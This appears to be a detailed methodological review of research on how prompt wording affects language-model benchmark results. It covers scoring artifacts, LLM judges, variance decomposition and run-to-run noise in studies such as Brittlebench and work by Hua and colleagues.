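Hua and colleagues argue that scoring errors of this kind account for much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all with greedy decoding. They used 12 templates for each of six benchmarks: three multiple-choice science tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA-Diamond), NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA.

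The researchers scored the results in two ways, except on SimpleQA, which had no conventional scorer. The conventional method was probability ranking for multiple choice, word overlap with the reference answer for NarrativeQA, and a program that extracts and simplifies the final expression for MATH. For the other method, they showed Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and asked whether the response matched the reference.

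On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under probability ranking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper twice gives the range under the judge as 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with that standard deviation because 12 values that span 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5. The researchers may have meant 0.017, which would fit.

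Under probability ranking, several templates scored near each end of the range, so the large swing did not come from a single outlier. The standard deviation was 28 points, close to the maximum of about 33 for twelve values that span 65 points. The lowest accuracy, 25%, is what blind guessing among four options would produce. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them, and five ask for a set phrase before the choice, such as "I have chosen option". A model that follows the set-phrase instruction will start with "I" instead of an option letter, which may be why probability ranking failed.

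Sampling error is far too small to explain the swing. If the test was the full set of 1,172 questions, noise would give the 12 accuracies a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points, even with the discordance rate at its maximum. The effect would recur on new questions, but it was an effect on the letter probabilities.

Whether any sensitivity remained under the judge can also be estimated, thanks to a statistic from the paper's human check. The researchers report Fleiss' kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, over the marks from the 12 templates. For right/wrong marks, it converts directly into the average discordance rate:

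d = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, κ was 0.77. With an accuracy of 90%, this gives a d of about 4%, although the estimate comes from only 50 questions. On 1,172 questions, the accuracies of 12 equally good templates would then have a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The observed standard deviation was between 0.46 and 0.48, depending on the judge, so there is no evidence that Gemma-2's written answers to new questions of this type would be more accurate with one of these templates than with another.

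The ranking of the models also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scorer | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
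| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's text gives 0.40 for the conventional scorer on NarrativeQA, but its table gives 0.59. On ARC-Challenge, the remaining disagreement is roughly what we would see if Llama 3.1 and Ministral, whose average accuracies differ by 0.9 points, swapped places under three of the 12 templates. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so item sampling error alone can reorder models with similar accuracy, and the correlation of 0.50 is little evidence about the effect of wording.

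Two older models also varied less under the judge. The standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral 7B v0.1, which suggests that low sensitivity under the judge is not limited to newer models. Llama 2, whose letters and written answers disagreed more in *My Answer is C*, had the larger reduction.

### Whether the scorer alone made the difference

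The multiple-choice comparison changed the task as well as the scorer. Probability ranking uses the letter probabilities before the model has written anything, while the judge reads a complete response, in which the model may have explained its reasoning or corrected for an awkward start. The result therefore shows that the letter probabilities depended heavily on the template and the written answers did not. The large swing is an artifact for someone who reads the answers, but it is a weakness for software that classifies texts by comparing label probabilities.

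A cleaner test is to score the same written responses with both the conventional scorer and the judge, which was possible for NarrativeQA and MATH. The NarrativeQA results support the conclusion, since rankings were much more stable under the judge. NarrativeQA's conventional scorer gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Its templates specify answer styles ranging from "clipped, clean" to "a shard of truth", so they could easily change the wording of a correct answer.

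On MATH, the two scorers agreed, and Hua and colleagues conclude that a well-designed rule-based scorer can be as stable as a judge. But the MATH templates were a mild test, because they differed mainly in their worked examples and in headings such as "Problem" or "Task". Unlike the multiple-choice templates, they did not vary the requested answer format.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller difference between letters and written answers. The study added typos to MMLU questions, swapped words and reordered options, then measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. When words were swapped, entropy for Gemma 7B was 0.53 by letters and 0.32 by written answers. For Mistral 7B, the written answers were slightly less stable, with entropy of 0.27 compared with 0.25 for letters. Reading the written answer removed some, but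 far from all, of the measured instability in three of the four models.

The problem with likelihoods also affects measures that do not use accuracy. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) proposed an index of how much the probability of a given response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the original. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, the index was 1.12 for changes of template and 0.16 for paraphrases. The index is an average of logarithms per token, so these values correspond to typical changes in probability by factors of about 3.1 and 1.2. A template that asks for "Option A" makes a bare "A" less likely even if the model's choice is the same, so the template figure probably includes a large effect of format.

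#### Could the judge have hidden real differences?

A lenient judge could make templates look more alike than they are. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a judge that accepts "An English author" as the answer to who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o scored written answers to a Polish legal exam uniformly higher than the official committee did. But grading an essay is much harder than comparing a response with a short reference answer.

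If a judge makes the same errors under every template, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − m − w)

A judge that accepts a fifth of all wrong answers would shrink a 10-point gap to 8 points. To shrink a 65-point gap to 1.7, m and w would have to add up to 97%, so the judge would give nearly the same mark whatever the answer was. Leniency therefore cannot explain the result for Gemma-2.

The human check confirms this. Three students graded the answers and were told to mark ambiguous ones wrong. On the three multiple-choice tests, their majority verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the judge's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98 or higher. On NarrativeQA, kappa was only 0.67, and the students agreed with each other about as weakly, so small real differences between templates could have gone unnoticed.

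A judge can also create differences between templates. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation over templates for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged the answers and 2.0 when Gemini judged its own. Hua and colleagues present the two judges as consistent, which is true of the other six models but not of this one. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, similarly found that language models used to extract answers make systematic errors. A tester can catch such cases by having a person grade, for each template, some of the responses on which two scorers disagree.

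### Stable averages over unstable items

The human check also shows why a small standard deviation is not enough to call a model robust. The table gives the share of questions that received the same mark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Model tested | Same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
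| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |

These shares are imprecise because each is based on 50 questions. The 95% interval is 74% to 93% for ARC-Challenge and 39% to 65% for GPQA-Diamond. Even so, about half of the GPQA-Diamond questions changed between right and wrong at least once, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that templates have minimal impact on correctness. The researchers did not repeat identical prompts, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, especially for GPT-4.1 mini, which runs on its provider's servers.

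Accuracy doesn't show such changes when losses and gains cancel, as they nearly did in the earlier example of 100 true/false questions. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right under template A. Under template B, it gets 60 of those wrong and 60 of the other 200 right. It scores 80.0% both times, but 120 items are marked differently. At that accuracy, the marks could differ on as many as 400 items with no change in the score.

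Larger tests make the average look even more stable. If losses and gains are equally likely and d is 12%, the typical gap between the two scores, √(d/n), is 1.1 points on 1,000 items and 0.35 points on 10,000, although 12% of the items change in both cases. A small gap is therefore enough for ranking models reliably, but it doesn't make individual answers reliable.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this pattern in 13 models on four benchmarks. They compared the label of each original answer with the most common label across several paraphrases of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both methods gave an accuracy of 16.9%, but the labels differed on 23.1% of questions.

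The abstract describes such figures as models alternating between correct and incorrect answers, but on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, responses could also be labelled "not attempted". On SimpleQA, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.0% on both the original questions and the paraphrases, yet 9.1% of its labels changed. Nearly all of those changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted. The 23.1% may therefore overstate how often correctness changed.

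Faulty paraphrases are another possible cause. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models averaged 3.3 to 6.4 points lower accuracy on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check that a paraphrase kept its meaning in 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed. If the other 7.6% had a different meaning, a model with 94% accuracy could lose up to 7 points of accuracy because of them, enough to explain the whole drop. When the researchers required a second model, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase, the share of changed labels fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 but barely changed for the weakest models. Bad paraphrases are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the weakest models' instability on GSM8K.

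Medical studies also show steady accuracy alongside changing answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models on questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but 8% to 23% of items received a different answer. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy on a clinical task could have very different flip rates, so choosing the most accurate prompt does not ensure stable answers.

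In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) accounted for run-to-run variation, although they added irrelevant text instead of rewording the question. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless letter strings before each question and sampled 20 answers with the added text and 20 without it. For each question, they calculated the absolute change in the share of correct answers, then subtracted the average change that resampling the original prompt would produce.

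GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was unchanged to one decimal place, but with the noise subtracted, its chance of answering a given question correctly changed by an average of 4.3 points. For GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 0.3 points and the average change per question was 2.4 points. Before the noise was subtracted, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change.

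## Checking claims about wording's share of the variance

Some studies report prompt sensitivity as wording's share of the variance in a model's results, such as half or 3%. Researchers calculate this share by dividing the variance by cause. The result depends on which causes they varied, and above all on whether they ran each prompt more than once.

### Dividing the variance into three parts

Suppose a model answers three items under three wordings, and each prompt is run three times. In the table, 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

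| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| Item 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 |

The model gets 18 of the 27 marks, so the total variance is 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222.

Part of that variance comes from differences in difficulty between the items. The model is right 100% of the time on item 1, 67% on item 2 and 33% on item 3. The variance of these three rates is 0.074, a third of the total.

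Another part of the variance comes from wording within an item. On item 2, the success rate is 100% under wording A, 67% under B and 33% under C, which again gives a variance of 0.074. Item 3 has the same variance and item 1 has none. The average over the three items is 0.049, or 22% of the total.

What remains is variation between runs of the identical prompt. In five of the nine cells the runs all agree. In the other four, they split two to one, which gives a variance of 0.222 in each. The average over all nine cells is 0.099, or 44% of the total. The three parts add up exactly:

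total variance = item part + wording part + run part

Wang's split into items and runs is the same calculation without the middle layer.

If the researcher had run each prompt only once, each cell would hold only its first mark. The marks would be 1, 1, 1 for item 1; 1, 1, 0 for item 2; and 0, 0, 1 for item 3. The item part is still a third of the total, but all the remaining variation now appears between wordings, so wording's share rises from 22% to 67%. Using only the second marks or only the third gives the same result. With one run per cell, the researcher cannot separate the wording part from the run part. Even three runs are too few for an accurate split, because each success rate is noisy and some of that noise counts toward wording until the researcher subtracts it.

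All three wordings in the table have the same accuracy, 67%. Wording can therefore account for a large share of the variance in marks when no wording is better than another. In fact, when there are many wordings and one run of each, the share is approximately

wording's share ≈ d / (2p(1 − p))

where d is the average discordance rate between wordings and p is the accuracy. A share of one half means that rewording changes marks half as often as it would if answers under different wordings were unrelated.

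### What Brittlebench measured

The best-known estimate of wording's share of the variance, up to half, comes from *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 edits to the questions of six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. Six edits damage the words, for example with typos, deleted function words or random gaps. Three pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. Three add a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase, and three are paraphrases by GPT-4o. The main experiments covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

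The paper's conclusion reports an accuracy loss of up to about 21%, a figure that comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Its average loss over all 15 edits was 4.7 points, compared with 4.0 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Claude. The paper's summary tables list the loss under the worst edit in each group, which is much larger than the loss from a typical edit. The table below gives the loss in points for some individual edits, without worked examples in the prompt. A negative number is a gain.

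| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Average of six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Deleted function words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Random gaps | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 11.2 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | −0.7 |

Typos did far more harm than paraphrases, but they were much more frequent than a hurried user's would be. At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of being a target. The random gaps were runs of up to ten spaces after about every tenth character, which broke up many words. Human annotators and GPT-5 checked a sample of the riskiest edits, and GPT-5 judged that only 5 of 2,400 had made a question unanswerable. The edits therefore preserved the correct answers, but the results mostly show how well models read damaged text.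 For every model except GPT-5, the edits closest to ordinary rewording had little effect or helped.

Assuming the six tests had their usual sizes, from a few hundred questions to 14,042, their average has a standard error of about 0.6 points at d = 0.2. Sampling noise of that size could explain most of the differences for paraphrases, but the losses from typos are far too large.

GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 4.1 points under five very different edits (split words, merged words, spaces around punctuation, a persona and an emotional phrase), but less than a point under each of the three kinds of padding. Wording could have caused this odd pattern, but so could a change in the provider's system between test sessions. Rerunning the original questions would have helped to tell these apart.

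The scorer may have contributed to the largest losses. The main text describes scoring the open models by the probabilities of the answer options, but an appendix describes another method, in which the model reasons freely and a program extracts the option from a marked answer field. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing among four or five options would get 20% to 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no answer the program could read.

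The study also includes HumanEval, a programming test, where damaging the words in the prompts reduced Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the damaged words into its code, which then failed to run. Copying them is a real weakness, but a different one from misunderstanding a reworded request.

#### Reading the confidence intervals

Romanou and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for the worst loss in each group by resampling the six benchmarks with replacement 10,000 times. Claude's worst loss from damaged words was 6.5 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 10.1. GPT-5's worst loss from paraphrasing was 5.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 12.4. The width of these intervals comes from differences between benchmarks, since the method does not resample items or repeat runs. Six benchmarks are also too few for an accurate interval.

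An interval that excludes zero is also weaker evidence than usual here, because the largest of several losses tends to be positive even when none of the edits matters. No published lower limit is below zero, and Llama-3.1-70B's worst paraphrasing result, −0.01, lies outside its interval of 0.00 to 0.98. For Claude, three harmless paraphrases would produce a worst loss of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points by chance, and the observed worst loss was 0.38. But for damaged words, the lower limit was above 3 points for every model, so those losses did not come from one unusual benchmark.

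#### Half of the variance

Prompt edits accounted for about half of the variance in scores for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because each prompt had only one run.

The true values lie further below the bounds for some models than for others. For open models scored by option probabilities, rerunning the prompt should change very little. For Claude, a share of 25% at an average accuracy of 77% implies that two versions of the prompt disagreed on at most about 9% of the marks. If repeating an identical request changed 1% of the marks, close to what Chen and colleagues measured for Gemini on another test, run-to-run variation would make up about a ninth of Claude's share, and if it changed 5%, more than half.

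Guessing is a bigger problem for the open models. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions under every wording. On the other half, its four options are nearly tied, so each change in wording effectively picks one at random. Its accuracy is 62.5%, and 40% of the variance in its marks lies between wordings, even though what it knows doesn't change. If it knows only a fifth of the answers, the share is about 63%. Real models often guess the same letter repeatedly, which lowers these figures, but a share near one half can arise mainly from questions the model can't answer.

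On MMLU and GPQA, edits accounted for more than half of the variance. The paper attributes this to saturation, arguing that models have reached similar levels on these tests, so robustness separates them. The score cannot show that, because the researchers calculate both parts of the variance within each model and then add them up, which leaves out differences between models.

Saturation can also raise wording's share of the variance, because little variation in difficulty remains when accuracy is near the ceiling. A discordance rate of 4% gives a share of about 8% at 60% accuracy, but about 42% at 95% accuracy. On GPQA, whose questions are hard for small models, guessing is a more likely explanation for a high share.

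Wording's share of the variance can also be high when accuracy is nearly constant. Gemma-2's written answers on ARC-Challenge were about equally accurate under all of Hua and colleagues' templates, but the agreement between templates implies a wording share of about 21%. This is not far below the figure for the commercial models in *Brittlebench*.

#### How easily rankings change

A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, counting any swap, even between two models with nearly equal scores. Suppose one model leads another by one point and an edit makes neither better or worse over all possible items. If the edit changes their marks independently, the change in the gap has a standard error of √(2d/n). The table shows how often the models would then swap places.

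| Items | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 31% |
| 14,042 | 0.4% | 3% |

A ranking of six models has five adjacent pairs, and a swap in any of them changes the order. Under scoring by option probabilities, the six models' average accuracies were 58.4%, 56.2%, 54.8%, 48.7%, 47.6% and 46.9%. With these gaps on a test of 1,000 items, harmless edits would change the order about three quarters of the time at d = 0.2. The accuracies in the appendix are further apart, so the order would change about 30% of the time. Chance could therefore explain between half and all of the reported changes. As with the ranking reversals in Sclar and colleagues' study, it would help to know in how many swaps one model led significantly under one prompt and the other led significantly under another.

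The rank correlations are more informative. With worked examples in the prompt, the models' rankings before and after an edit had an average correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 for the 12 edits other than padding. Swapping two neighboring models lowers the correlation by about 0.06, so these values amount to one or two swaps. For padding with quotation marks or line breaks, the correlation was 0.74 with worked examples, and 0.67 and 0.63 respectively without them. Padding rearranged the models much more than the other edits, perhaps partly because it affected how well the scorer could read each model's answers.

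### Studies that repeated their runs

Three studies measured both run-to-run variation and the effect of the prompt. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller studied creative tasks, and Messing studied errors in annotation and evaluation. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, studied survey questions about values.

| Study | Prompts compared | Runs of the same prompt | Same temperature for both? |
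|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and Gonnermann-Müller | 10 | 100 | Yes, each provider's default |
| Messing, MMLU | 4 | 8 | Yes, at each of three temperatures |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | 30 | 10, for one prompt only | Not for the open models |

#### Creative tasks

Haase and Gonnermann-Müller asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle and had an automatic system score the originality of each idea from 1 to 5. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model for 41%, and repeated runs for 11%. The remaining 12% came from the combination of prompt and model, since some prompts helped some models more than others. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% for the prompt, 51% for the model, and 34% for repeated runs.

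Runs and prompts are comparable here because the settings were the same. But most of the prompts were not rewordings, since five of them used well-known prompting strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet or to avoid generic ideas. If the model produces unusual ideas because the prompt asked for them, the task has changed. The three prompts with the highest average originality (3.81 to 3.89) were all of this kind, while the plain baseline scored 3.49.

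The other four prompts were minor variations on the baseline. If we recalculate the split for only these and the baseline, using the means and standard deviations in the paper's appendix, the prompt's share falls to about 10% and the share for runs rises to about 18%. That 10% still includes differences in what the prompts asked for. The two variations that scored above 3.55 asked for "inventive" ideas, which the baseline did not, and another banned titles and colons. Only the version with spelling errors clearly left the request unchanged, and it scored 3.48, practically the same as the baseline.

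A prompt can have a large effect and still account for a small share of the variance. For the number of ideas, the prompt's share was 4%, which the paper calls negligible, yet the prompt with the creative persona reduced the average from 58 ideas to 20. The share is small because the models differed greatly, from an average of 11 ideas for Mistral Nemo to 158 for GPT-5.2, and because some models' counts varied widely between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5.1's answers to the baseline prompt contained 216 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 132.

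#### Annotation and evaluation

Messing's study gave every model every item eight times under each combination of prompt and temperature, so the design can separate the effect of wording from variation between runs. He divides up the total variance of an average score.

On MMLU, differences between items made up about 80% of the variance of the average, and differences between prompts made up 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt because it broke his rule that equivalent prompts must ask for the same answer format. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before reaching an answer. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished responses wrong, the prompt's share would have been 70%. One badly formatted prompt can therefore greatly increase the prompt's share without any change in how well the models understand the questions.

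Messing also analyzes a safety test in which three language models judged whether 141 responses were acceptable, with the wording of the judges' instructions varied. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and wording by itself for less than 0.5%. But combinations of wording and judge accounted for a further 12.4%, which means that a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. These shifts partly cancel when results are averaged over several judges. A team that relies on one judge would face them in full, so wording could affect its results more than the 0.5% suggests.

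*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) shows how much a judge's individual verdicts can change without any new instructions. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers, an unchanged rerun moved the total score by about a point but altered the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. With new criteria that put accuracy first, that share rose by 6.7 percentage points to nearly 28%. Without the rerun, a researcher would have attributed the whole share to the criteria, about four times the increase over the rerun.

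Error from wording also differs from item sampling error in that it does not shrink as a test grows. Messing analyzed 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, and measured how often the 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all three judges and five prompts. In samples of 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, less often than in samples of 100. More items narrow the interval but do not remove the error from using a single judge and prompt.

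Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench, a test of software agents, produces intervals that separate none of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, while the leaderboard's own intervals separate 4. But the "prompt" in his calculation is the whole program that runs the agent, including its tools, so the result is not evidence about wording.

#### Cultural survey questions

Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, such as how important God is in one's life. They measured the effect of wording with 30 system prompts, ten phrasings in each of three tones. To measure run-to-run variation, they sent one of the prompts ten times with different seeds. They then added the standard deviations from these two tests and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. This ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, which they take to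 mean that noise is larger than the cultural signal.

The phrasings within each tone, such as "an average person" and "a typical individual", are close to true rewordings, although "a world citizen" arguably suggests different values. The tones are less clearly rewordings of each other, because the neutral prompts ask only for a response, while the combative ones call for a direct and decisive answer. On a ten-point scale, a decisive answer could reasonably mean a more extreme number.

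The comparison between wording and runs is unfair because the open models answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0 but the ten repeats at temperature 1. For one of these models, Yi-6B, answers varied more across the repeats than across the 30 prompts on all ten questions. This doesn't show that wording matters less than chance for Yi-6B, because if a change in wording shifts the probabilities but the most likely answer stays the same, the output at temperature 0 doesn't change.

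GPT-4o answered both sets at its default temperature, so the variation between its 30 prompts already includes run-to-run variation, and adding the variation from the repeats counts it twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper puts run-to-run variation at zero because the provider offers no seed setting. It could have been measured without one by sending the same prompt ten times at an ordinary temperature.

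The threshold of 1 is also stricter than it looks, because Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations directly, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound. Combining them by their squares, as is correct for independent sources of noise, lowers the ratio for Gemma2-2B's answers about national pride from 1.38 to 0.98, which would pass. The ratio also describes the noise in a single answer, whereas positions on the paper's cultural map are averages over ten phrasings and therefore less noisy. The 42% of combinations above the threshold is a fair reason not to ask a model a survey question only once, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from wording.

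### Why shares from different studies cannot be averaged

These studies divide the variance due to wording by different totals. In *Brittlebench*, the total includes differences between items but not between models. For creative tasks, it includes differences between models but not between items, because the tasks used only one object, a bottle. Adding very different objects could lower the prompt's share without changing its effect.

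Phrasing's share of the variance also depends on which questions the researcher chooses. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) splits the variance of numerical answers into a part from the user's purpose, a part from phrasing and a remainder from the model's uncertainty. In one task, a user asks how long a delivery route will take, and the number of stops varies. A wider range of stops increases the part from purpose and so reduces phrasing's share.

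Kunievsky and Evans also suggest that leaving out the remainder approximates the split at temperature zero. That works only if greedy answers behave like averages. Often they don't, because the greedy answer can stay the same after a large shift in probability or reverse completely after a tiny one.

Even with the same test and settings, the share of the variance that comes from repeated runs depends on the model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that on a programming benchmark, differences between tasks accounted for 59% of the variance for one model and 95% for another, which leaves 41% and 5% for repeated runs.

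When the total is the variance of an average, the share also depends on how many items and prompts were averaged. Messing's 2.7% applies to 200 items and four prompts. With one prompt, the same effect of wording would account for about 10% of the variance. With one prompt and 2,000 items, it could account for up to about 40%, because adding items shrinks their contribution to the variance but may not shrink most of the contribution from wording.

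Standard deviations in the original units avoid most of these problems. In the creative task, average originality on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 0.07 points across the baseline prompt and its four minor variations. The standard deviation across repeated runs of the same prompt was about 0.09 points. Adding more models of the same kind would not change either number, and readers can compare both with a difference in originality that would matter in practice.

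## Checking reports that rewording changes individual answers

A model that answers "yes" to a question and "no" to a paraphrase of it may also give both answers when asked the identical question repeatedly, so rewording may not have caused the change. Few studies of changed answers repeat the identical question to check for this.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is an early exception. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability of future events, such as a war or a fall in banana exports. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 questions, and the researchers removed invalid ones by hand. They counted a strong violation when the highest and lowest forecasts for the four phrasings differed by more than 20 percentage points.

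To reduce run-to-run variation, the researchers took the median forecast from three runs of each prompt at temperature 0 and six at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 30.8% of the questions. As a control, the researchers replaced the four phrasings with four word-for-word repeats, kept everything else the same, and found strong violations on 6%. With 104 questions, this gap is more than four standard errors, even if no question had a violation in both tests. New phrasings therefore changed GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts more than repeats did.

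It is less clear whether the wording itself favored higher or lower forecasts. The models wrote out their reasoning before each forecast. At temperature 0, a repeat mostly follows the same reasoning, while a new phrasing starts a new line of reasoning that could lead to a different forecast. If the model could as easily have arrived at 30% as at 60%, four phrasings would give scattered forecasts even if none of them favored a higher or lower number. The comparison at temperature 0.5 is better because repeats also get new reasoning. At that temperature, paraphrases led to strong violations on 22.1% of questions, but Fluri and colleagues show the matching repeats only in a histogram, and they say paraphrases and repeats differ most at temperature 0.

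The control also covers only GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 had strong violations on 12.5% of questions at temperature 0. If its rate on repeats had also been 6%, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so the evidence that rewording changes GPT-4's answers is weak.

At least one published paraphrase also changes the meaning of the question. The original question is whether a conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths, but the paraphrase is about 100 "casualties", a word that usually includes the wounded. A consistent forecaster should therefore give the paraphrase a higher probability.

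### Six phrasings of each question

The more wordings a study tries, the more questions will have at least one changed answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of questions.

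A model that gives its usual answer 94% to 97% of the time would reproduce the whole reported range through sampling noise alone. Suppose wording has no effect and each sampled answer has a 3% chance of differing from the model's usual one. All six answers then agree with probability 0.97⁶, or 83%, so about 17% of questions receive more than one answer. With a 6% chance of differing, the share is 31%.

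However, this calculation does not apply to the study by Lunardi and colleagues, because they always took the most probable token as the answer. With this greedy decoding, repeating a prompt would nearly always have given the same answer, so the paraphrases did change these answers. Some of the changes may have come from tiny shifts in probability between two nearly tied options. On every benchmark, fewer than 6% of questions received three or more different answers. This pattern would appear whether the models gave two options similar probabilities or rewording moved most of the probability from one option to another.

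The average also includes six models, out of 34, whose answers barely depended on the questions. Their accuracies are almost identical on every benchmark, all near 25%, so they evidently picked the same option number nearly every time. Rewording a question would therefore rarely change their answers. If it never did, the other 28 models must have changed 18% to 36% of their answers on average.

The quality of the paraphrases is a more serious concern. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. But HellaSwag consists of unfinished passages, and the task is to choose the right ending, so a completed passage may no longer fit any of the listed endings. The researchers defend the paraphrases by noting that the number of distinct answers grew steadily as they added wordings, and suggest that faulty paraphrases might have produced an erratic or inverse pattern.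 But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so this is not a real test.

Sampling noise may have affected one of their side experiments. Consistency fell by about 7% when the researchers sampled five written solutions to each question and took the majority answer. Without repeats of the identical question, we can't tell how much of this drop came from sampling.

The reported rate of change also depends on how changes are counted. Faghih and colleagues report that up to 47% of their sets of paraphrases contained conflicting labels. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, 39.8% of sets did, but in the same answers, the most common label differed from the original answer's label on only 21.8% of questions.

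### Asking for the incorrect options

*Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) tested six models for a more blatant kind of contradiction by asking which options of a multiple-choice question were correct and then which were incorrect. In one five-option example, GPT-4 named C as correct and then listed C, D and E as incorrect.

To score such pairs, the researchers assume that a model considers any option it doesn't list as incorrect to be correct. They compare these options with the ones the model named as correct. The score is 0% if the two sets are identical and 100% if they share no options. Averaged over three mathematical tests, the score ranged from 40% for GPT-4 to 80% for Llama-3-8B.

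Five repeated runs gave nearly the same average scores, with standard deviations below 0.8 points. Replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate", and "incorrect" with matching words, usually moved the scores by less than 5 points and never by more than 10. The high scores therefore do not depend on one unusual run or one choice of words. But individual answers can vary even when an average over thousands of questions is stable, so these results do not establish that reversing the question changes more answers than repeating or paraphrasing it.

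A proper control would apply the same score to two runs of the same prompt and to two paraphrases of it. Ahn and Yin instead measured randomness and paraphrasing by counting the distinct answers in five attempts and dividing by five. Even a model that gives the same answer every time gets 20% on that scale, so the numbers are not comparable with the scores for reversed questions.

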